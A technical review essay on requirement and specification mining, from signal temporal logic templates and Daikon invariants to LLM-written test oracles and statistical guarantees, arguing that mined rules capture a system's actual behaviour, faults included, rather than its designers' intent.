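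The defense depends on the engineer refining the formulas before anyone uses them as tests. Jin and colleagues do not describe how the engineer should do this. Given a mined overshoot of 100 units, the engineer could keep the number, lower it to a limit the engine ought to respect, raise it to leave a margin, or discard it. Each option requires knowledge from outside the simulations, such as what pressure the manifold can withstand. If the engineer keeps the number because the controller seems to work, the draft becomes the specification without anyone having decided that it should.

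The position paper also raises the possibility of learning requirements directly from traces, so that control designers no longer have to understand and write templates. But in the diesel case, the designers' wishes entered the procedure through the template and its tolerance. If a tool also learned the shape of the formula from the traces, those wishes would have to enter some other way.

### Toyota's 2016 study

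For some purposes, engineers need only a description of how a system behaves. In *Combining Requirement Mining, Software Model Checking and Simulation-Based Verification*, Yamaguchi, Kaga and colleagues (2016) worked on a simulated production engine whose controller has 300,000 lines of C code. They planted a fault that appeared only in a rare combination of conditions, then tried to find it in one software module with a model checker. A model checker analyzes a program to determine whether any input can break a given rule. In this case, the rule was that an actuator's output stays below 150. It came from the requirements for the whole system, so it didn't have to be mined.

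The rest of the car determines the module's inputs, so a model checker run on the module alone reports cases that cannot happen. Its first counterexample involved an atmospheric pressure of 3.5 bar, more than three times the normal pressure at sea level. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore used the mining loop to find a range for each input in simulations of the whole system. The mined ranges were 0 to 5,310.9 rpm for engine speed and 0 to 1 bar for atmospheric pressure. Within these ranges, the model checker found a different counterexample, at 1 bar.

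That counterexample concerned only the module. To check whether the full system could produce it, the researchers used a search tool to steer the simulated engine as close as possible to the same combination of inputs. The tool found a run in which the actuator's output broke the limit. The combined method was over 20 minutes faster than simulation-based search alone. It also automated a tedious step. When Yamaguchi applied model checking to a single module in 2012, the job took 560 minutes, half of it spent relating the module's counterexamples to the system.

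In this study a simulation checked the counterexample, but the researchers' slides don't mention an engineer checking the ranges. The pressure range shows why such a check would be useful. Its upper bound of 1 bar probably reflects the simulator's settings, since standard pressure at sea level is 1.013 bar and actual pressure rises higher in fine weather. The model checker would miss a fault that appeared only at 1.03 bar. Faults hidden by too narrow a range go unnoticed, unlike the false alarms caused by too wide a range.

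### What engineers have reviewed

Jin and colleagues do not report how many mined formulas engineers accepted, changed or rejected for the diesel engine. That count would be the most direct evidence of whether refinement works. Other studies with industrial partners or reviewers describe other kinds of checks on mined results.

Ackermann, Cleaveland and colleagues describe a pilot study on an automotive electronics application in *Automatic Requirement Extraction from Test Cases* (2010). They mined candidate rules from test inputs and outputs, then used automated verification to decide which ones held in general. They write that these rules "may thus be seen as requirements". Tests that covered the software's full structure gave more complete rules than tests written without regard to it. Verification is considerably better than trusting the traces because it removes rules that were accidents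 of the tests, but it cannot remove a rule that the software always follows because of a bug.

Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues (2019) did ask engineers, in *Automatic Failure Explanation in CPS Models*. Their tool, CPSDebug, helps locate faults in models of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It sorts simulation runs by whether they satisfy a handwritten STL requirement, mines properties of the model's internal signals from the runs that pass, and reports which properties a failing run violates. In one test the researchers altered an entry in the engine lookup table of an automatic transmission model, the same kind of fault as in the diesel controller. CPSDebug narrowed 51 variables to 4 and pointed to the altered entry.

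The intent here comes from the handwritten requirement, and the tool can't explain a fault that never violates it. The journal version, *CPSDebug* (Bartocci, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of an aircraft control system whose backup components mask a failure. It also says that the mined properties capture "the correct and intended behavior" of the system. That is too strong for the paper's transmission tests, because all 100 runs came from a model that already contained the fault. The properties describe how that model behaved on the runs where the fault caused no violation.

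Three engineers reviewed the tool's output, one each from a large car manufacturer, a vendor of simulation software and a smaller company that makes testing tools. One found the output potentially very useful and two found it somewhat useful. All three said they would experiment with the tool, although two could not clearly follow how one anomaly led to the next. The researchers had told the engineers in advance what the fault was, and asked how well the output helped them understand it, but not whether each mined property was right.

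The closest thing to a review against designer intent is in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), for which researchers worked with the engineers who had developed the attitude control software of a small satellite called ESAIL. Their tool, EPIcuRus, takes a requirement that people have already written and learns an assumption, meaning a condition on the inputs under which the software meets that requirement. This is a different task from mining the requirement itself, but the researchers and engineers also worked out the correct assumption by hand, from the design model and the satellite's documents, and so could check the learned assumptions against an independent reference.

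They ran the tool 100 times with settings that favored detailed assumptions. A model checker could not prove any of the results because the formulas were too complex. The handwritten assumption consisted of two inequalities, each with the same ten terms. The two most influential terms appeared in 59 to 88 of the learned assumptions, depending on the term and the inequality, and the other eight in 17 at most. The coefficients of the influential terms were often far off. The engineers still considered the results useful for finding flaws. They generally know which inputs ought to matter, so if an expected input is missing from the learned assumption, the component may have a fault. As with the diesel engine, the result was informative because somebody already had an expectation to compare it with.

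With settings that favored simple formulas, 16 of 100 runs produced an assumption that the model checker could prove. All 16 were simpler than the handwritten one, and they fell into three patterns. Under one, for example, the requirement holds whenever the satellite's estimated speeds around two of its axes are low. The engineers confirmed that the formulas were informative enough to be useful, but the researchers report only this overall judgment, not a verdict on each formula.

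While writing the assumption by hand, the researchers and engineers noticed that the design model didn't match the satellite's design documents. The mistakes were in the documents, and the engineers corrected them.

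## Software rules inferred from programs that contain bugs

Software researchers had encountered the diesel controller's problem about a decade earlier, in ordinary programs. A tool that checks programs needs a specification, and programmers seldom write one. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) proposed learning the rules from programs that already work. These rules concern how programs use an application programming interface (API), the set of functions for accessing a library or an operating system, and particularly the order in which programs call those functions. For example, a server that takes network connections has to create a socket (an endpoint for communication), prepare it with the calls "bind" and "listen", accept each connection, and close the socket at the end.

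The example program in the paper follows this order, except that a bug makes one exit from its main loop skip the final "close". The source code contains both the correct and the faulty path, with nothing to mark which is which, but a recording of the running program shows the faulty path only if that run takes the faulty exit. Ammons and colleagues base their method on this difference and on the observation that "common behavior is often correct behavior".

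### How frequency stands in for correctness

Ammons and colleagues start with the most ambitious version of the task, which is to take unlabeled recordings, some of which may be faulty, and find a state machine that generates exactly the correct behaviors. They show that this is impossible because the same recordings could have occurred whatever the correct behavior is, so they give no basis for choosing one rule over another. The same reasoning applies to the invented machine with peaks of 90, 95 and 97.

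Removing the faulty recordings doesn't help enough. Suppose the learner receives an endless stream of correct examples in which every correct behavior eventually appears. A theorem that E Mark Gold published in 1967 rules out a general solution even then. Any finite batch of examples fits an infinite set of behaviors and also a finite one, and the learner has no reason to prefer either. (The preference for tight formulas in signal mining is a way of forcing that choice.)

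One specification-mining project deals with buggy programs by assuming that a hidden state machine produces the recordings and gives correct behavior a high probability and incorrect behavior a low one. The learner then has to approximate these probabilities, a problem that concerns only the recordings. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, describes this as taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do.

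The tool records each call with its inputs and results, and links calls that handle the same object, such as socket number 7. It cuts the recording into short scenarios around a call that the user has picked, and replaces "7" with a general name so that similar scenarios look alike. A learning program turns the scenarios into a state machine whose steps are weighted by how often the scenarios use them. Finally, a component called the corer deletes the steps that a run is unlikely to take, including those that come from rare bugs.

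### Sixteen programs and one written rule

Ammons and colleagues tried this on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. Copy and paste in X11 relies on a mechanism called the "selection". An X11 manual states in English that a program taking ownership of the selection must pass along the timestamp of the event that triggered the request, such as a mouse click. The researchers could therefore compare the mined rule with a written statement of intent, which nobody had for the gearbox.

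The miner did not find the rule when trained on all the programs. There were few recordings, and several of them broke the rule. So an expert guided the training. The expert approved a specification mined from the first program, and the tool checked each further program against the current specification. If a program passed, its recording joined the training set without inspection. If it failed, the expert looked at the failing scenarios and either rejected the recording or added it to the training set, which widened the specification.

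Apart from the starting program, four of the 16 programs passed without inspection, and six failed only because the specification was still too narrow. The remaining five broke the manual's rule. Two of those had real bugs. The other three used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol, which was harmless, and Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual should state more clearly where its rule applies. As with the ESAIL satellite, the comparison also exposed a gap in the documents.

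The final state machine has six states and matches the manual's rule very closely. This is good evidence that a miner can express such a rule and save an expert some reading, but much weaker evidence that common behavior is correct. Nearly a third of the programs departed from the written rule, and the vote failed until someone who knew the manual removed the offending recordings. The training set was also too small for the corer, so the expert did the coring by hand. In a later comparison, the corer and the expert disagreed on five of 27 states.

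Ammons, Mandelin and colleagues (2003) argue in *Debugging Temporal Specifications with Concept Analysis* that specifications need debugging just as programs do. A person can debug one by deciding which short traces are acceptable, but there may be hundreds of them. Their tool, Cable, clusters very similar traces by the attributes they share. The person still has to know what the interface is for, but can examine clusters instead of single traces. On specifications from the group's own miner, they report that Cable required on average less than a third as many decisions as examining traces individually, and in one case 28 instead of 224.

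### Likely invariants

Daikon, the best-known tool of this family, reports "likely invariants", which are properties that held at a given point in a program on every run it observed, not just most of them. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) give examples in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*: a variable is constant, is never zero, stays in a range a ≤ x ≤ b, or depends linearly on another variable. The range is the closest software equivalent of a tight STL bound.

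Daikon reports only properties that hold on every run, so a single faulty run can remove a rule the designers intended. If they want x never to be zero and one faulty run in a thousand sets it to zero, Daikon drops "x is never zero" from its list, and the user never sees the property that the fault violates. The corer would have kept this property because it goes by how often a behavior occurs.

*Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reports an encouraging early evaluation. The tool rediscovered the invariants that accompany programs from David Gries's work on program derivation, and its output helped with a change to a C program that had no written invariants. But Gries's programs do what their author wanted, so a tool that describes them accurately also recovers the intent, and they can't show what happens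 when behavior and intent differ.

### Deviation as evidence of a bug

Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, used common patterns to look for errors directly. They inferred what programmers must have believed from source code instead of runs. If a line of code reads the memory a pointer refers to, the programmer must have believed that the pointer was not null, meaning that it referred to something. If the next line tests whether the same pointer is null, the programmer must have believed that it could be. These beliefs contradict each other, so a checker can report an error without knowing which one is true.

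Other beliefs are only probable. A single piece of code may call function B after function A by coincidence, but if thousands of pieces do so and one does not, the exception is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues rank suspected errors by the strength of the pattern, so that a person can start with the most likely ones.

Both techniques depend on disagreement within the code. Suppose every program that takes a lock must release it, and one in a thousand doesn't. The checker flags that program. If none of the thousand releases the lock, there is no contradiction or deviation to detect, and a miner will return a rule in which programs never release it. If only one releases it, the checker flags the only correct program. The wrong table entry in the diesel controller produced no disagreement, because every simulation of that version used the same table.

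### Thirty students and three Java classes

Most of these methods end with a person reviewing the results. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) measured how well people do this. They gave 30 students at two South Korean universities one Java class each (a stack, a matrix or a polynomial), with 84 to 127 Daikon invariants printed in the code. The students first wrote five invariants of their own to get to know the class. They then had 35 or 60 minutes, depending on the university, to mark each Daikon invariant as correct or incorrect.

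Daikon inferred invariants from 1,000 random tests per class, and between 17% and 35% of those invariants were false. To identify the false ones, the researchers ran 100,000 more tests and a second, hand-written test program for 24 hours, then manually checked the invariants that no test had violated.

On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. Random guessing would misjudge about half. The published percentages are consistent with counting unmarked invariants as misjudged, so wrong answers were probably somewhat rarer. An earlier study had described classifying invariants as relatively easy, but its participants had the help of a program checker. Staats and colleagues tested whether factors such as grades, years of experience and invariant length predicted how well students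 judged, and found none that predicted much.

In this experiment, an invariant was correct if it was true of the program as it stood. Staats and colleagues told the students to treat the program as right, as testers do when they check that a new version still behaves like the old one. They wanted to exclude the question of what the program *should* do. They also removed all preconditions, the conditions that a caller has to meet, because these express an intention "which a tester cannot possibly know". The error rates therefore only cover judgements about what the program does. A reviewer who wants to check intent has to understand what the invariant means and also judge whether anybody wanted the program to behave that way.

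One invariant of the stack class misled many students. The class has a function that returns the top item, or null if the stack is empty. Daikon reported that the function returns null exactly when the stack is empty. This is false, because a caller can put a null on the stack and read it back. Yet the class's designer may well have intended it, and Staats and colleagues say that such invariants can be "possibly intended or desirable". A student who marked it as correct lost a point but may have understood the design perfectly. The usual worry about mined formulas is that they are true of a system but unwanted by its designers, but this example suggests that they can also be false and wanted.

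### Alarms that developers would act on

Researchers can also test mined rules by counting the bugs they help find. *How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) did this on 200 open-source Java projects, and *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs* (Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues) later extended the work. While the projects' tests ran, a monitoring tool checked the calls against 182 rules that people had written from Java's documentation and 17 that a tool had mined from program traces. At least two reviewers examined most of the violations. When they judged one to be a real bug, they sent a fix to the project's developers, who could accept or reject it. In most earlier studies, the researchers alone decided what counted as a bug.

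| Rules | Violations inspected | Bugs | False alarms | Undecided | Share of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 652 | 110 | 530 | 12 | 82.81% |
| Mined | 200 (random sample) | 4 | 186 | 10 | 97.89% |

The last column leaves out the undecided cases. The developers accepted 76 of the 95 distinct bugs the team reported and rejected three, so the reviewers seem to have been good at recognizing real bugs. But nobody asked the developers about the violations the reviewers had dismissed. The whole process took about 1,200 hours.

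The comparison between people and miners is rough. The 17 mined rules came from a single set of 223, most of which had problems that kept the team from using them, and the team had also set aside 21 hand-written rules. One mined rule produced 101 of the 186 false alarms. It closely resembles a hand-written rule about iterators, objects that step through a list, which says that a program should check whether there is a next item before requesting it. The hand-written version produced 150 false alarms and found four bugs. A program that has just checked the length of the list can safely skip this check. Following the rule is a common and sensible habit, but programmers are not obliged to do so. Legunsen and colleagues point out that the rule is also the standard teaching example in research on mining and monitoring.

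The mined row is discouraging for Engler's idea, since only about one in fifty departures from the mined pattern was a bug. However, the monitor did not rank its alarms, and Engler and colleagues meant to use ranking to deal with coincidences.

The row for hand-written rules may matter more. Documentation is much closer to intent than a trace is, yet more than four in five alarms were still false. In a later check of 18 larger and better-maintained projects, using only hand-written rules, 85.95% of alarms were false. Even for rules whose wording in the documentation implied a definite error, the figure was 91%. A sentence such as "you must do this first" leaves out exceptions that an experienced reader assumes, and the formal version is enforced without them. Replacing mining with careful reading of the documentation would therefore remove only part of the problem.

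### Test assertions written by language models

Language models can draw on new sources, including comments, documentation, function names and what they have learned from other programs. Researchers have asked whether this helps them generate accurate descriptions of what code should do, in particular when they write test oracles, the parts of tests that define the expected result. Older generators such as EvoSuite run the program and copy its output into the oracle, on the assumption that the program is correct.

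Much depends on the model's input. Of the approaches that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews, 75% give the model the program under test, whose correctness is in question, 30% give it a specification and 20% give it documentation. AugmenTest is a partial exception. *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) describes it as inferring the intended behavior from documentation and developers' comments, much as other tools write postconditions from plain-language descriptions.

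In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) gave four models a method, a test without its final check, and a proposed assertion, and asked whether the assertion was correct. The method was either the original from one of 24 Java projects or a version with a fault they had inserted. An assertion counted as correct if it held for the original. A model that judged assertions by the method's intended behavior would give the same answer for both versions. The figures below show how often each model accepted an assertion when it was also given the documentation and the whole class.

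| Model | Correct assertion, original code | Correct assertion, faulty code | Wrong assertion, original code | Wrong assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% | 38% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% | 34% | 22% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% | 52% | 23% |

All four models accepted correct assertions less often when the code was faulty. Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that the models follow the code's actual behavior more than its expected behavior. This is less certain because the models also accepted fewer wrong assertions when the code was faulty (right half of the table), and for two of them that drop was much larger. Some of the effect could be a general tendency to answer "incorrect" when the code looks odd.

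A second experiment shows more plainly that the models got some of their information about intent from names that developers had written. Developers give tests names such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath", which states the expected result. When the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points and Codestral's by up to seven.

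In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied the question using 145 accepted code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They injected small faults that the projects' own tests missed. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, the old code and the faulty new code, and had it write a test for the changed lines. The model could revise its work for up to six rounds, until the test passed. The researchers then ran each test on the faulty version and on the original.

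Between 8% and 17% of the tests, depending on the project, passed on the faulty code and failed on the original, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the original. Most of the others had the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call with default values crashed, and the generated test asserted that the call should crash.

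The procedure makes this outcome more likely. A normal test generator keeps a test only if it passes on the code at hand, and a test that passes on faulty code cannot reveal the fault. The tests that revealed faults in the study were still failing when the rounds ran out, so a normal generator would have discarded them. The experiment therefore measures the procedure more than the model's grasp of what the code is for, and stronger models might detect more faults if the procedure let them report a failing test. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a study of 22,374 altered programs in which many generated tests still matched the original behavior. Familiarity with how such code usually works could keep a model from treating a fault as correct, or make it overlook a deliberate change.

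The researchers followed the tests that enforced a fault through as many as 49 later changes. At the end, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only when the fault was present. Nearly all the rest dropped out because somebody had rewritten the code. A developer who repairs such a fault sees a test fail and has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. The proposal to mine requirements from version 0 of a controller and check later versions against them carries the same risk, although the studies of that method did not follow any mined formula for as long.

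In both experiments with language models, "intended" behavior means what the original program did before the researchers altered it. That is a reasonable stand-in for the designer's intent in well-tested projects, but if the original already had a bug, a test that copied the bug would have counted as correct.

### From function calls to signals

The impossibility argument of Ammons and colleagues applies unchanged to signals, because unlabeled traces of engine pressure, like unlabeled calls, don't depend on what the designers want. Signal mining also resolves every disagreement in favor of the system, as test generation does. A test generator rewrites a test that fails on the current code, and a mining loop loosens a formula as soon as the falsifier finds a run that violates it. If the designers wanted the stricter formula, the loop has loosened it to allow a bug.

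Voting among runs does not carry over to tight parameters. The corer would probably discard one faulty run in a thousand, but the most extreme run sets a tight bound, and falsifiers are designed to find extreme runs. An engineer could instead fit the bound to 99% of the runs, which would protect it against a rare fault but also exclude rare behavior that the designers need, such as emergency braking.

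Votes are also better evidence when the voters are independent. Different programmers wrote many of the X11 programs, so agreement among them is evidence of how people understood the interface. A thousand simulations of one controller share the same code and lookup tables, so their agreement adds little to the evidence from a single run. Deviation could be informative for signals where independent designs exist, for example if controllers from several suppliers had to do the same job, or where a part fails in one car out of a fleet.

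Deviations in function calls are easy to count because a call is either present or missing. Two pressure curves always differ a little, so someone has to decide how much difference matters, as the diesel designer did with the 10% tolerance. But because these differences can be measured, an engineer with several hundred alarms to inspect could rank them by robustness, which the Java monitor did not offer, and start with the largest violations. A small violation may still be serious if the limit protects a part that breaks just above it.

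Signal names help less than test names, because a test name can describe the whole expectation, while "engine speed" identifies only what the sensor measures. A language model that knows about engines might recognize that a pressure that never settles looks wrong, since it would look wrong in nearly any engine. But the model can learn whether a car's top speed should be 120 or 155 miles per hour only if somebody has written it down, because that is a design decision about one car.

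## Learning from normal runs only: TeLEx and the limits of a trace set

In the earlier cases, Jin and colleagues had models they could run thousands of times, and Ammons and colleagues had a manual. An engineer who receives only recordings from cars on the road has neither, and can't safely record more by trying dangerous inputs in real traffic.

Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, introduced a tool for this situation in 2017. It takes traces of normal operation and a template, and fills in the blanks without running the system and without negative examples. (A 2019 version can also build up the structure of the formula.)

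### Why high robustness selects a useless formula

Many settings of the blanks hold on every trace, and choosing the one with the highest robustness fails, as Jha and colleagues show with a car that enters a turn. Their template is "if the steering angle is at least 0.2, the speed falls to α or below within 6 seconds". In the example trace, the angle reaches 0.2 after 2 seconds and the speed readings over the next 6 seconds are 14, 12, 10 and 8, so the formula holds for any α of at least 8. Its robustness is 0 at α = 8, 2 at α = 10 and 992 at α = 1,000. A tool that maximizes robustness therefore keeps raising α until every car satisfies the formula.

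If the tool instead searched for the robustness closest to zero, on either side, 7.99 would score almost as well as 8, although the formula with 7.99 is false on the trace. The absolute value of robustness also has a sharp corner at zero, where the answer lies, and gradient-based optimizers handle such corners badly.

### The tightness score

Jha and colleagues replace robustness with a score that peaks just inside the boundary. For a single comparison with robustness r, such as speed ≤ α, the score is

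P(r) = 1 / (r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

The user chooses β, and a larger β gives a sharper peak closer to the boundary. The scores below use β = 20 and a speed reading of 8.

| α | Robustness r | Score P(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.99 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.15 | 0.15 | 4.14 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.001 |

At α = 10, for example, e^(−βr) is e^(−40), which is practically zero, so the score is 1/2 − e^(−2), or about 0.36. A false comparison always scores below zero, and a very loose one scores barely above zero.

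The best value here is 8.15, so the score builds in a margin of 0.15 in whatever unit the signal uses. This can matter when the signal's range is small. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same score with β = 20 on signals scaled to run from 0 to 1, where a margin of 0.15 is 15% of the range.

TeLEx scores a whole formula much as robustness does, taking the lowest score in the window for "always" and the highest for "eventually". It also multiplies these scores by factors that favor long windows for "always" and short ones for "eventually". With several traces, it maximizes the lowest trace score.

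For "always", this produces very tight bounds. Suppose the invented machine's signal starts at zero in each of three runs and peaks at 90, 95 and 97. At the start, the signal is so far below any possible bound p that the comparison scores only about 0.01. The tool can raise that lowest score only by reducing p. It can keep reducing p until the moment of the highest peak has an equally low score, which happens at about p = 97.0005 with β = 20.

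The "eventually" operator causes a problem that Jha and colleagues don't mention. If α is 14.15, the first speed reading in the turn, 14, is 0.15 inside the bound and scores 4.14. If α is 8.15, the last reading, 8, gets the same score. Because "eventually" takes the best score in its window, the two settings tie, even though the car satisfies the looser bound without slowing down. Taken literally, the 2017 definition doesn't single out the value near 8 that motivated it.

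### What TeLEx found

Jha and colleagues first tested TeLEx on a mathematical curve, t·sin(t²), whose correct bounds they could calculate. The largest template had 24 blanks, an upper and a lower bound for each of 12 one-second stretches. The mined formulas had a robustness between 0.02 and 0.12, on a curve that swings by more than ten units in each direction. Because the score is smooth, TeLEx could use its slope to guide the search, and it ran 30 to 100 times faster than an optimizer that didn't use the slope. The slower method failed to finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 blanks. These results are good evidence that TeLEx finds tight values efficiently.

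In another test, two simulated agents guarded a 10-by-10 grid, each moving toward the nearest intruder, with at most two intruders present at once. TeLEx mined two properties from 1,000 time steps: the agents neutralize every intruder within 39.001 steps, and they stay at least 4.998 units apart. Jha and colleagues call the separation "an emergent property", since it results from the agents' movement rule and the two-intruder limit, not from a programmed minimum distance. Intruders appear at eight places along the edge of the grid, each 5 units from the next, which probably explains the number. A designer surely wants the agents not to collide, but would have no reason to require a separation of 4.998 units.

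The third test used real data from 221 seconds of driving on El Camino Real in the San Francisco Bay Area. TeLEx found that the speed stayed at or below 22.01 whenever the steering angle was beyond 0.2 in either direction. It also mined limits on the torque that the driver applied against a turn, 1.06 for turns in one direction and 1.25 for turns in the other. A designer would probably want the same limit in both directions, so the difference more likely comes from the bends on that stretch of road and how the driver took them.

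Jha and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract such relations from "good manual driving data" and enforce them on autonomous cars. Someone would first have to judge that the driving was good, and even then, a car that swerved around a child at a speed of 23 would violate the mined rule.

### What positive examples can settle

Gold's 1967 theorem, which ruled out a general solution for program rules, states the difficulty more exactly. A language here is any set of strings, and it can represent a set of permitted behaviors. In his abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold asks whether a learner receives enough information to determine which of a class of possible languages is the unknown one. The learner sees strings from the language one at a time and guesses after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes.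 Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

The proof supposes that a learner succeeds on every finite language. We show it a few strings from the infinite language, repeating them until it guesses that the language contains only those strings. Then we add another string and repeat the whole set until it guesses the slightly larger finite language, and so on without end. Over the whole sequence, the learner sees every string in the infinite language, but it changes its guess infinitely often.

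A template avoids this trap by restricting the candidate formulas. If the only candidates are "always x ≤ p" for different values of p, and the runs eventually come arbitrarily close to the true bound, the tight value of p approaches that bound. Random sampling also helps. According to Jha and colleagues, James Horning showed in 1969 that a learner can converge on the correct grammar with probability one if the examples are drawn at random according to the probabilities that grammar assigns. Dana Angluin later extended this result to other formal languages.

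In all these results, though, the "correct" language is the one that produced the examples, including any faults. Even a perfect learner with unlimited data from the invented faulty controller would converge on 97 or more instead of the intended 92.

### Choosing the smallest formula that permits the least

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to choose a formula without a template, using linear temporal logic on finite sequences of events. The smallest formula that fits the examples is the trivial "true", and the strictest is a list of the examples, which rejects every new run. So the user sets a maximum size, and the program looks for a formula within that size that holds on all the examples and is minimal, meaning that no other formula of the permitted size holds on all the examples and allows only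 a proper subset of the same runs.

There can be more than one such formula. Suppose somebody records two runs of a lift door, "closed, closed, open" and "closed, open, open", and allows formulas with at most two parts. "The door starts closed" and "the door eventually opens" both hold on both runs. Neither implies the other, and no formula of that size is stricter than either. The program returns one of them. A designer might want both, or might care only that the door never opens between floors, which the recordings don't cover.

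To find a minimal formula, the algorithms generate their own negative examples. For instance, when a new candidate is stricter than the current formula, one algorithm generates a sequence that only the current formula permits and treats it as negative from then on. The sequence counts as negative because the algorithm is built to select stricter formulas, not because anyone has judged it undesirable.

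Roy and colleagues tested two algorithms on 12 common patterns of temporal formula, generating 10,000 sequences from each. The faster algorithm returned a formula at least as strict as the original for five patterns, and the slower one did for three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed something the original forbids, despite the 10,000 correct examples. The faster algorithm used a shortcut that gives up the guarantee of a minimal formula, and both had a time limit. A stricter formula isn't necessarily a success either, because it rejects some acceptable runs.

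They also learned formulas from simulated flights of a drone, after sorting the recordings into three groups of similar flights. One formula states that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll, which could reflect how the drone turns. Another states that the drone either always glides or never glides. That may accurately describe a group of short recordings, but as a requirement it would forbid the drone from switching off its motor partway through a flight.

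Preferring short, strict formulas is sensible when there is no other basis for choosing, and it makes the output readable. But this preference is the learner's, and the requirements a designer has in mind may be long, full of exceptions, or permissive.

### More traces, fewer false alarms and more hidden faults

A large enough set of recordings might make these preferences unimportant. For a tight bound on a peak, we can calculate how much a larger set helps.

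Suppose n runs come independently from the same source, and no two have the same peak. The next run is then as likely as any of the others to have the highest peak of all n + 1. The chance that it exceeds the tight bound is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of peaks.

Suppose a fault shows up in 1% of runs. The chance that the set contains at least one faulty run is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If faulty runs always peak higher than normal ones, the tight bound has a 1/(k + 1) chance of catching the next faulty run, where k is the number of faulty runs already in the set. The last column averages this chance over the possible values of k.

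| Runs in the set | Next run breaks the bound | Set contains a faulty run | Next faulty run breaks the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 10% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 10% |

With 10 runs, the bound catches nearly every faulty run, but only about one alarm in ten comes from the fault. With 1,000 runs, nearly every alarm comes from the fault, but nine in ten faulty runs raise no alarm. More traces fix the overfitting but also make the tight bound more likely to include faulty behavior.

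The 1/(n + 1) calculation applies only if the process that produces the runs stays the same. It no longer applies if engineers record in summer and use the learned formula in winter, or if they replace the controller's software. It also fails if the runs influence one another, for example when an engine gets warmer from each run to the next. Ties between runs usually make violations rarer than 1/(n + 1). If a safety cutoff holds the peak at exactly 97, many runs will reach 97 and none will exceed it.

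A falsifier deliberately chooses traces in a way that violates the assumptions. After a thorough search, ordinary runs will probably break the bound far less often than once in n + 1 runs, but nobody can say how much less often because that depends on the search. A falsifier is also much more likely than random sampling to include the fault in the traces.

The sample size n is also easy to miscount. The El Camino Real recording has more than 13,000 samples, but neighboring samples are nearly identical and all of them come from one drive, so n is 1 when predicting the next drive. Even if the next drive came from the same source, it would have about a 50% chance of violating each mined limit.

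### What statistical guarantees cover

Researchers have recently attached formal guarantees to calculations of this kind. The scenario approach, for example, fits a few unknown numbers to random samples and then bounds how often new samples will violate the result. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the guarantee as two nested probabilities. The inner one is the share of future cases that violate the result, and the outer one is the confidence that this share is small. The guarantee holds for any distribution, but according to the survey, satisfying a constraint in most cases may not be enough where safety is at stake.

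When a single tight bound is fitted to n runs, the chance that more than 1% of future runs will break it is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at about 300 runs, which gives an engineer 95% confidence in the bound. But if a fault affects 1% of runs, then by the same calculation the 300 runs are 95% likely to include a faulty one, and the bound will have been fitted to it.

Conformal prediction, another family of methods, generalizes the 1/(n + 1) argument. To bound the next peak with a probability of at least 1 − a, the engineer sorts the n observed peaks in ascending order and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, as the bound. For 95% and 100 runs, this is the 96th peak. With 10 runs, the position would be 11, but there are only 10 peaks, so ten runs are too few for any finite bound at that level.

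Soroka, Sinha and Lall (2025), in *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees*, apply conformal methods to unlabeled runs only, the setting closest to TeLEx. They learn a formula and an interval that contains the robustness of a future run with a chosen probability. The guarantee holds even if the user picks poor building blocks for the formula, so it is not evidence that the formula describes anything worth requiring.

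Other methods need labeled runs, and their guarantees apply to the labels. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) learn a formula that separates successful runs of a robot arm from failures. For a new run, the method returns a set of possible labels (success, failure or both) that contains the true label with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs.

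In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to place block A in a basket, then block B, without violating a constraint. The learned formula requires only that block A stay inside a certain box from step 24 to step 38, and doesn't mention block B. It still misclassified only about 2% of the test runs, and at a guaranteed coverage of 99% the method returned one label per run on average. Li and colleagues call the formula "simplified yet sufficient". It is sufficient for telling these recordings apart, presumably because few of them show the robot succeeding with A and failing with B. As a requirement it is too weak, because a robot that puts A in the basket and drops B on the floor would satisfy it.

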